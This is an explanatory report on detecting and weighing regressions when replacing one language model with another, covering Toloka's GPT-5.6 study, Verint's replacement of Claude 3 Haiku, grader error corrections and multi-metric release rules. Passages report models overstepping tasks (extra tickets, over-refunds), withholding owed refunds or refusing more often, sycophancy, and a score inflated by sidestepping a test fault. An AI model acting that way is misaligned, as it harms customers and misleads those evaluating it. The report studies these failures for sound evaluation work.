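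Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares two models' internal workings instead of their answers. This could in principle find behaviors that rarely appear in the answers, but a single comparison can produce thousands of candidate differences, few of them important. The researchers suggest that such a tool might have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy before release, but this is a guess, because they had tried it only on open models.

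### Toloka's 711 workflows

In July 2026, Toloka published a case-by-case comparison of GPT-5.5 and two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, on 711 business tasks from airlines, travel, logistics, manufacturing, fast food and bank staffing. In each task, the model had to read records and company policy, act through software tools, and leave a database exactly as an expert had specified. Each model tried every task five times at medium reasoning effort and five times at extra-high.

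At medium effort, the average success rate was 65.7% for GPT-5.5, 62.0% for Sol and 57.0% for Terra. The gaps were similar at extra-high effort. The 95% interval for Sol's gap to GPT-5.5 at medium effort is 1.8 to 5.7 points, so luck with these tasks is unlikely to explain it. However, Sol did better than GPT-5.5 in manufacturing, and six industries are too few to predict results in a seventh. Sol scored about the same as GPT-5.5 on the hardest tasks and fell furthest behind on tasks that other models usually solved.

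Toloka then looked at every task that one model passed at least four times out of five and the other at most once. Across the four comparisons there were 123 such regressions and 30 such fixes. If the models had been equally good, chance would have produced about as many of one as of the other, so luck probably explains no more than about a quarter of the regressions. A Claude Sonnet model reviewed each case twice. The ranges show where the two reviews differed:

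| What went wrong | Cases out of 123 |
|---|---|
| Did something extra, such as opening a second ticket | 39–43 |
| Changed the right record but entered a wrong value | 30–31 |
| Found the relevant rule but misapplied it | 23–28 |
| Left out a step or stopped early | 16–17 |
| Followed a defensible reading of an unclear task | 4 |
| Failed to find the information | 3–4 |

In one case, a traveller had paid $697, of which $35 was non-refundable. The model worked out the correct refund of $662 but then refunded $697. A test that graded only the model's explanation would have missed the error.

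Toloka describes the pattern as a model that does the intelligent part and then keeps acting. That fits the largest group of cases, but not those where the model stopped early or misapplied a rule. Toloka gave every model the same instructions and does not report rewriting them for GPT-5.6. An instruction to stop after the required change might have prevented some of the extra tickets, so the table doesn't show whether the failures come from lost ability or from a prompt that no longer fits the model.

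Toloka has a commercial interest in the result. It runs Toloka Arena and advertises it above the article. *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* describes Toloka Arena as a private benchmark of agents doing business work. The article's advice not to choose models by public leaderboards is in Toloka's interest because the company has its own tests. Outsiders can download the results and scripts but not the content of the tasks.

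On the other hand, Toloka disclosed possible problems with its own tests. It found five tasks with possible grading faults and calculated that removing them would change no result by more than 0.2 points. It also acknowledged that it ran GPT-5.5 in April and May and GPT-5.6 in July, so a change in OpenAI's service could explain part of the gap. The tests don't simply favour older models, since all eleven other upgrades Toloka measured on the same tasks were improvements.

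### One case from start to finish

A smaller team can inspect its regressions in a similar way. Suppose an electricity supplier uses a language model to read customers' emails and enter the refund each customer is due. The supplier tests a new model on 1,000 stored emails and finds 50 breaks and 90 fixes, as in the earlier example. In one of the breaks, a customer who moved out on March 14 asks for a refund of the standing charge, a fixed 50p a day, for the rest of the month. The correct refund for those 17 days is £8.50, which the old model entered. The new model entered zero.

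The team first reruns each flipped case 20 times with each model. It doesn't count the original answers, because it picked these cases for the new model's mistakes. On this email, the old model is right 19 times and the new one 7 times. Chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 7,000 tries, so the regression is real even after allowing for the other 49 cases rerun. The team also reruns a random sample of cases that didn't flip, because Cacioli found that a single run can miss many reliable changes.

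Next, someone who knows the refund rules reads an answer from each model. A colleague has labelled the answers A and B in random order and removed the grades, because a reader who knows which answer failed will tend to find fault with it. In a separate check, Toloka's human reviewers knew which model wrote each answer and how it had been graded, and they agreed with the grade in 228 of 230 selected cases. The grades may have been good, but this is weaker evidence than the same agreement from reviewers who hadn't seen them.

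Answer A enters £8.50. Answer B enters zero, explaining that the customer seems to be owed money but that the model may not promise refunds. The reader prefers A, so the grader was right. The team traces B's explanation to a line in its prompt, "Do not promise refunds", which an engineer had added because the old model was too generous. The new model takes the line more literally. To confirm this, the team tests the new model without the line, just as Anthropic removed lines from Claude Code's prompt in its ablations. The new model now gets 18 out of 20, so the cause is a prompt tuned to the old model.

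The team then estimates how often the problem would occur in real use. It uses a random sample of 500 recent emails, because staff had chosen many of the stored emails for being difficult. In the sample, 10 emails (2%) ask for a refund after moving out. The supplier gets 3,000 emails a week, so it should expect about 60 of these, though the sample is consistent with anything from 30 to 110. With the old prompt, the new model fails on 65% of them and the old model on 5%, so switching models would add about 36 mistakes a week.

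Finally, the team rates the harm. Each mistake costs a customer roughly £8.50, and staff can correct it if the customer complains. The mistakes total about £300 a week, so they are worth fixing but not an emergency. A different regression might affect only one email a month, but from someone who depends on a home ventilator and is asking about a power cut. The team should record frequency and harm separately, because a single score combining them could rank the ventilator case below the refunds.

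### Five causes and what each calls for

The same steps can lead to other causes, which need different responses:

| Cause | Typical sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The gap disappears when the team reruns both models | Take the case off the list |
| Wrong grader | A reader who hasn't seen the grade accepts the failed answer | Correct the grader and regrade both models |
| Prompt tuned to the old model | The new model succeeds with a revised prompt | Change the prompt and rerun the whole test |
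| Broken format | The content is right but the software can't use it | Specify the format more strictly, or make the software more tolerant |
| Real loss of ability | The new model still fails after the team has ruled out the other causes | Retrain the model, keep the old one for these requests, add a check, or accept the loss |

A faulty grader can badly distort a score. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a set of tasks about reproducing research results, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed such problems and gave the model less restrictive software to work in. OpenAI's low score for GPT-5.5 on hateful content also came partly from a grader marking acceptable translations as failures.

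Gains can be just as misleading. In Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, Marius Buleandra of Anthropic recalls a newer model that seemed to score nine points higher than its predecessor at data analysis. When he read the records of both models' work, he found that the newer one tended to limit how many rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a fault in the test software. Much of the gain disappeared once he fixed the fault.

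If a language model does the grading, the team also has to use the same version of it for the old and new answers. Upgrading a grader can make it worse on some answers, as happened with the search-relevance models in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*. A team that graded the old answers before an upgrade and the new ones after it could mistake a change in the grader for a change in the product.

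A revised prompt solved the problem with the refund email, but without the warning about refunds, the new model might pay people who are owed nothing. The team therefore has to rerun all 1,000 emails and compare the old model using the original prompt with the new model using the revised one.

Broken formats are often easy to see when inspected. In a small manual study, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found Claude models that added explanations when asked for code alone, or wrapped their output in extra data. Strict scoring counts such answers as failures even when the content is right. Sometimes the new model rejects the request itself. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) describes replacements that no longer accept an old setting for the length or randomness of answers, so changing the model's name in the code does not restore service.

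A team should test the other explanations before concluding that the model has lost an ability, since a lost ability is the hardest cause to fix. Customers can't retrain a vendor's model, but for errors like the $697 refund, they could use ordinary software to compare the amount paid with the amount calculated, or require a person to approve the refund.

### False alarms across many slices

After inspecting single cases, a team usually wants to know whether whole groups got worse, such as emails in Spanish or complaints about meters. Suppose it tests 20 slices and calls a fall significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

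1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Holm's correction limits the chance of wrongly flagging any slice as worse to at most 5%, even if the tests are not independent. The team ranks the 20 p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 5%/20 (0.25%), the next with 5%/19 (0.26%), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. If the three smallest are 0.1%, 0.4% and 3%, only the first slice counts as worse, though all three would have counted without the correction. Toloka applied Holm's method to its eight main comparisons, and GPT-5.6's losses remained significant.

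The correction also makes real regressions harder to detect. A team can limit this effect by choosing a few important slices before it sees the results. For cases where testing is expensive, *CASPER* (2026) proposes choosing slices by using the kind of change to predict which are most likely to have regressed. Its evaluation covers only software repair, so teams working on other tasks would need to check that the method works for them.

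No correction can account for slices that a team invents while reading the failures. If five of the 50 broken emails happen to mention a landlord, "emails about landlords" will look like a problem because the team chose that slice after seeing the failures. The team can test whether the problem is real on landlord emails that neither model has seen.

### Reading the fixes too

People tend to open the failures first, but someone who reads only broken cases will think the new model is worse, even if it fixed more cases than it broke. The supplier could instead read 25 of its 50 breaks and 25 of its 90 fixes, chosen at random. If 5 of those breaks and 10 of those fixes are serious, it can estimate about 10 serious breaks and 36 serious fixes in the full test. The two counts have to be scaled up separately because each sampled break represents 2 breaks in the full test, while each sampled fix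 represents 3.6 fixes.

In Toloka's 30 fixes, GPT-5.6 most often succeeded by applying a policy correctly where GPT-5.5 had rushed, or by finishing work that GPT-5.5 had left incomplete. In one case it refused an "executive override" that GPT-5.5 had accepted against the rules. A company that mainly worries about staff talking the system into exceptions could reasonably care more about that fix than about several duplicate tickets.

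### Keeping a set of must-pass cases

When a team finds an important regression, it can add the case to a set of tests that every later version must pass. Anthropic recommends keeping this set separate from harder tests that measure progress. The regression set's pass rate should be close to 100%, and hard tasks can move into it once the product handles them reliably. Many teams may have no such set. Kim matched 5,139 code changes on GitHub to the retirement of a particular model, and only 4.5% of the change descriptions mention an evaluation or regression suite, although some programmers will have tested without writing it down.

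To find the cases that got worse, the team also needs a large enough test set and has to look at individual results. OpenAI's *Evals API Use-case* (2025) uses ten groups of phone notifications to show developers how to detect a bad prompt. It compares the overall scores of a good prompt and a deliberately bad one. This can catch a prompt that ruins most answers, but not one that breaks one case and fixes another.

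Requiring a perfect score in a single run is too strict. A model with a 98% chance of passing each of 100 cases will pass them all only 13% of the time. If the team runs each case 20 times and requires at least 17 correct answers, it will pass the whole set about 94% of the time. But a case whose pass probability has dropped to 80% would still meet this looser rule 41% of the time. For the ventilator email, the supplier might want a stricter rule and more runs.

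Must-pass cases become outdated when the world or the product changes. If the supplier starts charging by the month instead of the day, £8.50 becomes the wrong refund, and a model that follows the new policy will fail the case. Customers may also start asking about things the set doesn't cover, such as charging electric cars. Arize recommends refreshing the set when the product, the test software or the mix of users changes. Recording why each case was included helps people check later whether the reason still applies.

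A team can also overfit the must-pass set by adjusting its prompt until those cases pass. If the new version passes 99% of the must-pass refund emails but only 88% of fresh ones, the engineers have probably fitted the prompt to the examples. The supplier can guard against this by hiding some cases from the people who write prompts and regularly replacing those cases with recent emails.

Even a well-kept must-pass set favours the old model, because the team built it largely from cases that the old model handles well or that engineers have already fixed. The new model can match the old one on these cases or do worse, but it gets no credit for correctly handling emails that the old one always got wrong. Failures on a must-pass set can therefore be a good reason to delay a release, but the team needs a fresh sample of ordinary requests to judge which model is better overall.

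## Verint's replacement of Claude 3 Haiku: turning mixed results into a decision

A team can use a must-pass set and a fresh sample of requests to find out what a new model does better and worse, but it still needs a way to decide. Verint, which sells customer-service software, had to replace Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in a product that answers questions for call-centre staff while they talk to customers. The product handles 5.3 million chats a month across six regions. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company chose a replacement.

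Verint had to replace Claude 3 Haiku. According to Kim, Anthropic shut the model down on April 20, 2026, after giving 60 days' notice. Kim estimates that 82% of the GitHub changes replacing a retired model came after its shutdown, and the median change came 39 days after it. For Claude 3 Haiku, 86% were late, compared with about 14% for an OpenAI service whose shutdown was announced a year ahead.

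Two people read a sample of the late changes and classed only 40% as repairs to something in use. They classed most of the rest as planned changes with no mention of a fault. Some failures went unnoticed, however. One program for identifying breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time, so its users didn't see the error. Popular projects made the change no earlier than obscure ones.

### From eleven models to two

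Casey and colleagues' method has six steps:

1. List the models that pass the company's checks on bias, privacy, licensing, cost and regional availability.
2. Drop any that can't reliably produce the format the product needs.
3. On each test set, count how often each model says it doesn't know, and compare its correctness with the old model's.
4. Drop any model that refuses significantly more often, responds significantly more slowly, or shows a measurable decrease in correctness on any test set.
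5. Check the style of the remaining models' answers. If necessary, revise the prompt and test again.
6. Choose one or more models that together cover every region and type of input, using price and quality to decide between them.

Eleven models passed the company's checks. Two open models from OpenAI failed at the second step because they could not consistently write the XML that Verint's software reads. Qwen3-32B had a similar problem, but the team fixed it by adding examples of the format to the prompt.

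The team then used 200 questions from HotpotQA, a public test, and a smaller internal set about customer-service documents. (The paper gives 51 internal questions, but its percentages fit 94.) Three models failed on correctness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well but took 1.7 to 1.9 seconds to respond, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 for the old model. It would have been an odd choice anyway, since Anthropic had retired it from its own service in October 2025. Five models remained:

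| Model | Internal test (points) | HotpotQA (points) | Price | Listed regions outside the US | Reads files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (old) | – | – | Middle | 4 of 4 | Yes |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | +12.8 | +8.2 | High | 1 of 4 | Yes |
| Qwen3-32B | +9.8 | +6.4 | Low | 4 of 4 | No |
| Qwen3-235B | +9.1 | +5.6 | Middle | 1 of 4 | No |
| Nova Pro | +5.6 | +6.8 | High | 2 of 4 | Yes |
| Nova 2 Lite | +4.9 | +4.8 | Middle | 1 of 4 | Yes |

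Claude 4.5 Haiku had the largest gain on both tests, but Verint made Qwen3-32B its main model and chose Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for work that involves files. Claude 4.5 Haiku would have cost more and left three regions without a model. Its lead over Qwen was also uncertain, because the 90% intervals for their gains on the internal test overlapped (6.5 to 19.9 points for Claude, 4.2 to 16.2 for Qwen). Qwen responded in about 0.6 seconds, which matters to someone on a call with a customer.

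Casey and colleagues write that their choice covers every region. That is true for ordinary questions, but Nova 2 Lite is available in only one of the four listed regions outside the United States, and they don't explain how the product will read files in the other three.

The team had expected to need new prompts. It tried five for Nova 2 Lite, some written by hand and some by software, but none was clearly better than the prompt for Claude 3 Haiku on both tests. Two of the software-written prompts raised correctness on the internal questions but also made the model refuse about three times as often.

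### A grader that accepts wrong answers

Verint did not have the staff to check every answer by hand, so it used Claude 4 Sonnet to compare each one with the source documents and mark it right or wrong. Three people graded a sample to measure how often Claude 4 Sonnet's grades were wrong. On the internal questions, it accepted about 90.5% of right answers (the true-positive rate) and 37.5% of wrong ones (the false-positive rate).

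A grader like this makes models look more alike than they are. Suppose the old model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one 700. The grader accepts 724 of the old model's right answers and 75 of its wrong ones, for a score of 799. It accepts about 634 of the new model's right answers and 112 of its wrong ones, for a score of 746. The new model gives 100 fewer correct answers, but its score is only 53 lower.

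Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction for a single model's score. Applied to the difference between two models, it becomes

true change = observed change ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

With Verint's figures, an observed fall of 5 points means a true fall of 5 ÷ (0.905 − 0.375), or about 9.4 points. That estimate is rough because the sample had only 14 wrong answers for measuring the false-positive rate. The 90% interval for that rate is 19% to 58%, so the true fall could be anywhere from 7 to 15 points. Verint had 54 hand-graded answers for its internal set. In an example from Lee and colleagues with a slightly better grader, a team needs about 200 to estimate one model's accuracy with an interval 10 points wide.

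The correction also assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for both models. If the new model's mistakes are more persuasive, the grader might accept 45% of them instead of 37.5%. A new model that is right 77% of the time would then get the same score, about 80%, as an old model that is right 80% of the time. Because the correction only divides the observed change, which is zero here, it would miss the three-point drop in accuracy.

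*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with the same grader error rates can make the comparison less accurate. On biology questions with known answers, the better of two small models led by 4.8 points, but one grader's scores put it 12.7 points behind because the grader was much worse at judging that model's answers than the other's. Correcting both scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind. In mathematics, where the two models were almost equal and the graders were about as good as Verint's, the same correction still produced a false lead of 6 to 9 points.

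Fiedler recommends measuring the grader's errors separately for each model, and making a weaker claim if they differ. Verint had 54 hand-graded answers, about five per model, which is too few to check for such differences. Casey and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that their grader treated the models equally, because it could see reference material. That helps, but the grader and the top scorer were both Claude models. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models from the same company tend to make the same mistakes, so the grader may have been more likely to miss Claude 4.5 Haiku's errors than Qwen's.

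Casey and colleagues used a different correction, which makes changes smaller instead of larger. They gave every answer a 50% chance of being right, then updated that chance using the grader's verdict. On the internal questions, an accepted answer has about a 71% chance of being right and a rejected one about 13%. A 5-point fall in accepted answers therefore becomes 5 × (0.71 − 0.13), or 2.9 points, less than a third of the 9.4 from the standard formula. The estimated difference between models shrinks because every answer starts at 50%, whichever model wrote it.

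This doesn't undermine the choice of Qwen3-32B, because a clear gain is still clear after the scale changes. But it means the changes in Verint's results, and the intervals around them, are probably too small, which matters most for models close to the limit.

### The rule Verint wrote and the rule it applied

Verint's written rule was to drop a model that showed a "measurable decrease" in correctness. Only Nova Micro showed one, falling 9.3 points on the internal test. The team also dropped Nova Lite and Google's Gemma 3 27B, explaining that their intervals included negative values, so it couldn't be confident they had improved. That applies a different rule, rejecting a model unless it has clearly improved.

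The table applies both rules to the internal test, along with a non-inferiority test that tolerates a loss of up to 5 points:

| Model | Change and 90% interval | Reject a clear loss | Require a clear gain | Rule out a loss over 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Micro | −9.3 (−15.9 to −3.6) | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.6 (−4.8 to +6.0) | Kept | Rejected | Kept |
| Nova Lite | +0.7 (−4.8 to +6.4) | Kept | Rejected | Kept |
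| Nova 2 Lite | +4.9 (+0.2 to +10.1) | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Qwen3-32B | +9.8 (+4.2 to +16.2) | Kept | Kept | Kept |

With the written rule, as with OpenAI's significance tests, a team is more likely to keep a bad model the fewer questions it uses. The rule Verint applied instead leads a team to reject good models when the test is small. Casey and colleagues acknowledge that they may have dropped some models unnecessarily. This did little harm because five others passed, but if none had, they would have had to relax the rule or let the product stop working.

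*Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) suggests a non-inferiority test for replacing a predictive model with a cheaper or simpler one, which is close to Verint's situation. The candidate passes if the whole interval for its change lies above the margin, which is −5 points here, so it doesn't have to show a gain.

Gemma barely passed, with a lower limit of −4.75 points against a cutoff of −5. A 95% interval would extend to about −5.7. With the standard correction for grader errors, the lower limit would be roughly −15. Gemma may well be as good as Claude 3 Haiku, but 94 questions and a lenient grader aren't enough to establish that.

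Drug regulators have used such margins for decades. In its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), the European Medicines Agency (EMA) strongly discourages setting the margin after seeing the results, because nobody can then be sure that the results didn't influence it. The 5 points in the table were chosen that way. The agency also warns against choosing a margin just because a small trial can meet it. Verint's grader is also insensitive, and the EMA points out that insensitive measurement makes two treatments look alike, which can let an inferior one pass.

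A cheaper model could justify a larger margin. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), allows a larger margin if the new drug has shown some other important advantage. The EMA does not accept an advantage that the company only expects. Verint knew Qwen's price before testing the model, so it could have decided in advance how much accuracy to give up for the saving. It had less reason to give up accuracy for fewer complaints or happier staff, which it had not measured.

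### Breaks inside a rising average

Verint would have applied any of these rules to the average change on each test set. If a new model fixed 20 of the 94 internal questions and broke 8, its score would rise by nearly 13 points and it would pass easily, even if all 8 failures concerned just one of the dozens of large companies Verint serves. The tests were also only in English, although the product supports several languages.

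Verint's calculation subtracts one model's result from the other's on every question, so the company could have listed the questions where the result flipped, but the list would have been unreliable. If both models answer a question correctly and the grader's errors are independent, the grader will accept the old model's answer and reject the new one's 8.6% of the time (0.905 × 0.095). That would produce five or six false breaks across 65 such questions. A real break would appear on the list only 57% of the time, because the grader accepts so many wrong answers.

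This is a good reason not to reject a model over the list alone, but the list is still worth reading. Someone could check 28 flipped answers in an afternoon, and would easily recognise a cluster of failures about one customer's documents.

### Spotify's rule for A/B tests

Live trials also produce mixed results, such as more listening but more crashes. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out the rule that the streaming company Spotify uses. It releases a change only if all of these are true:

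- At least one success metric, which the team wants to improve, is significantly better.
- Every guardrail metric passes a non-inferiority test, so the team has ruled out a loss larger than the margin.
- No metric is significantly worse.
- No check finds a fault in the experiment itself, such as an unexpected imbalance in the number of users in each group.

In their example, a team wants people to play more music without taking listening time away from podcasts. The success metric is minutes of music, and the guardrail is minutes of podcasts. The team also checks that the number of users who have a crash does not rise.

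Verint's rule was stricter than Spotify's in one respect, because it required a clear gain on both test sets. Gemma did not clearly improve on either set, so it would also fail Spotify's rule if correctness were the only success metric. But if Verint used price or speed as the success metric and correctness as a guardrail, a cheaper or faster model that was about as accurate could pass. That approach seems better suited to a company that aims to keep quality steady.

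A change can pass a non-inferiority test and still be statistically significantly worse. If the margin is 5 points and the confidence interval runs from −3 to −1, the team can be confident that there is a loss and that it is tolerable. The FDA would count this as non-inferior, but Spotify would block the release. Spotify's rule is safer when a loss probably points to a bug. It is harder to defend when the team knowingly accepted a 3-point loss in exchange for something else. With millions of users, even a trivial loss can also be statistically significant.

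Each added guardrail makes a team more likely to reject a good change by mistake. If each test has an 80% chance of passing a harmless change and the tests are independent, five guardrails will all pass 33% of the time, and ten only 11%. Schultzberg and colleagues solve this by making each test more powerful. With ten guardrails and one success metric, each test needs about a 98% chance of passing a good change to keep the overall chance at 80%, which takes roughly twice as many users. A team that can't get that many users should choose fewer guardrails.

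Guardrails block many releases at Spotify. According to the company's summary of *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics*, updated in May 2026, it rolls back 42% of its experiments after they detect regressions. That figure doesn't show how many of those changes were harmful. Spotify also accepts in the paper that its rule sometimes doesn't fit, for example when a decision depends partly on outside factors the experiment can't include. The retirement of a model is such a factor.

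### Four rules that choose different models

The choice of rule can matter as much as the test results. Suppose the electricity supplier from the earlier example is considering three models to answer its emails, and has tested them on enough emails to ignore chance:

| Type of email | Old model | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing (70% of emails) | 88% | 95% | 92% | 89% |
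| Moving home (20%) | 80% | 84% | 76% | 79% |
| Power cuts (10%) | 90% | 74% | 90% | 90% |
| **Weighted total** | **86.6%** | **90.7%** | **88.6%** | **87.1%** |

Model A passes emails about power cuts to staff when it can't answer them. Model C makes fewer mistakes on these emails, but it once told a customer who depends on a home ventilator to wait for the power to come back.

If the supplier chooses the highest weighted total, it gets Model A. The best argument for this rule is that it helps the most customers and doesn't let a small group block a large gain for everyone else. But the result depends on the weights, which here reflect only how common each type of email is. If an email about a power cut matters more than 3.6 times as much as any other, Model A is worse than the old model. Schultzberg and colleagues warn that a company usually needs long research to agree on a single combined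 measure, and that one measure may not suit a large and varied business.

If every type of email must score at least 75%, Model A fails and Model B has the highest total of the remaining models. A floor guarantees everyone a minimum and, like Google's child-safety thresholds, guards against a series of small losses. However, this floor still allows Model B's score on emails about moving home to fall from 80% to 76%. It would also reject a new model that scored 70% on some type of email where the old one scored 60%, leaving customers with the worse model.

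If no type of email may lose more than 2 points, only Model C passes. This margin protects people who rely on what already works, but it favours models that change very little, and Model C improves the total by only half a point. Unlike a floor, the margin also lets small losses add up over successive replacements, unless the team keeps comparing new models with the same earlier version.

A veto on dangerous advice to vulnerable customers rules out Model C because of a single answer. The case for a veto is that no number of correct bills makes up for a death. US drug policy, as quoted in FDA guidance, has a similar exception that requires a new treatment for a life-threatening disease to be as effective as existing ones when a weaker drug could endanger patients. But if the team applies a veto without checking the old model, it may keep the more dangerous one in use. For example, it would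 reject a new model that gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 1,000 such emails even if the old one does so in 5. A veto also covers only the harms that someone thought to name.

If the supplier applies all four rules together, it will reject all three models. This isn't necessarily a mistake, but the supplier should know before testing that it may happen. A reasonable compromise is to use each rule where the argument for it is strongest. The supplier could reject any model that causes more of the named harms than the old one, set margins for the few types of email where it has specific obligations, and use the weighted total to choose among the remaining models. Verint did something similar when it used accuracy to eliminate models, then price and availability to choose between the rest.

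### When breaks outweigh fixes

A weighted total requires a team to decide how much worse it is to break an answer than to leave one unfixed. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, Xu and Wu found that 8.2% of SuperGPQA questions reliably improved and 5.0% regressed. If the improvements and regressions are of similar size, shipping is worthwhile when

8.2 × gain from a fixed answer > 5.0 × cost of a broken answer

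Shipping is therefore a net loss if a broken answer does more than 1.64 times as much harm as a fixed one does good (8.2 ÷ 5.0). For someone using the model for general knowledge, the harm and the good are probably about equal, so GPT-5.5 is the better choice. For a business that has built software around the old answers, the harm could easily be twice the good, because staff have to find each broken answer, apologise for it and repair it.

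The break-even point is uncertain because the percentages represent only 41 improved and 25 regressed questions. The true ratio of improved to regressed questions could be anywhere from about 1.0 to 2.7. The ratio also varies between upgrades. It was 2.25 from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol on the same test, but 0.6 from GPT-5.5 to Sol on the olympiad mathematics questions. At 0.6, shipping would make sense only if a broken answer did much less harm than a fixed one did good.

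The size of the changes also matters. If pass probability rises by an average of 40 percentage points on the improved questions and falls by an average of 50 on the regressed ones, the break-even point drops from 1.64 to about 1.3. A team can account for this by adding up the changes in pass probability instead of counting questions.

Verint prefers "I don't know" to a confident wrong answer, which further complicated the decision. Claude 3 Haiku refused 11.7% of the internal questions and Qwen3-32B only 3.2%. Suppose 85 of every 1,000 questions go from a refusal to an answer, and 60 of those answers are right and 25 wrong. The change is an improvement only if a wrong answer does less than 2.4 times as much harm as a right one does good. Verint's main comparison includes correctness and refusals but not wrong answers, so readers can't work out whether Qwen meets that condition.

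### The cost of waiting

Delaying the switch can also cost money. Suppose a business has 100,000 requests a week with the same proportions of fixes and breaks, and each fix is worth £1. If each break costs £1.20, the new model's fixes are worth £8,200 a week and its breaks cost £6,000, so a four-week delay would lose the business £8,800. If each break costs £2, the new model loses £1,800 a week, so waiting is better. If the team repairs half the breaks during those four weeks, the new model will then gain £3,200 a week.

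This comparison works only while the old model is available. If Verint had missed its deadline, each day without a model would have left about 177,000 chats unanswered. A replacement that was 5 percentage points less accurate than Claude 3 Haiku would take 20 days to add that many wrong answers. A wrong answer may do more harm than no answer, which makes an outage somewhat less bad by comparison, but a company close to a shutdown date should usually accept a model it would otherwise have rejected. It can avoid this choice by starting to test replacements early. Casey and colleagues write that they have had to replace their models about once a year, and the answers they graded by hand can be reused in the next comparison.

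A team also has options between replacing the model everywhere and rejecting it. InfoQ's *Beyond Win Rates* (2025) reports that Spotify counts an experiment as successful if it gives a clear reason to ship, to abort, or to change the product and test again. The electricity supplier could use Model A for emails about billing and moving home, and keep the old model for power cuts as long as the vendor still offers it. After that, it could send the power-cut emails to Model B or to staff. With Model A on 90% of emails and Model B on the rest, the total would be 92.3%, higher than with any single model.

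A gradual rollout is more useful when the team expects the new model to be better but isn't sure its tests cover everything. If the team doubts a few measurements, such as Gemma's, grading more answers by hand may take less work.

Verint split the work between two models. The cheapest handles most requests and the other is used where Verint needs file reading, but Verint now has two models to test and eventually replace. It also moved away from the company that had retired its old model, which only about 8% of the projects in Kim's study did. Qwen3-32B is an open-weight model, so Verint could run it on its own machines for as long as it wanted. It would have to pay for those machines, though, and still decide when a newer model's improvements justified the cases it would break.
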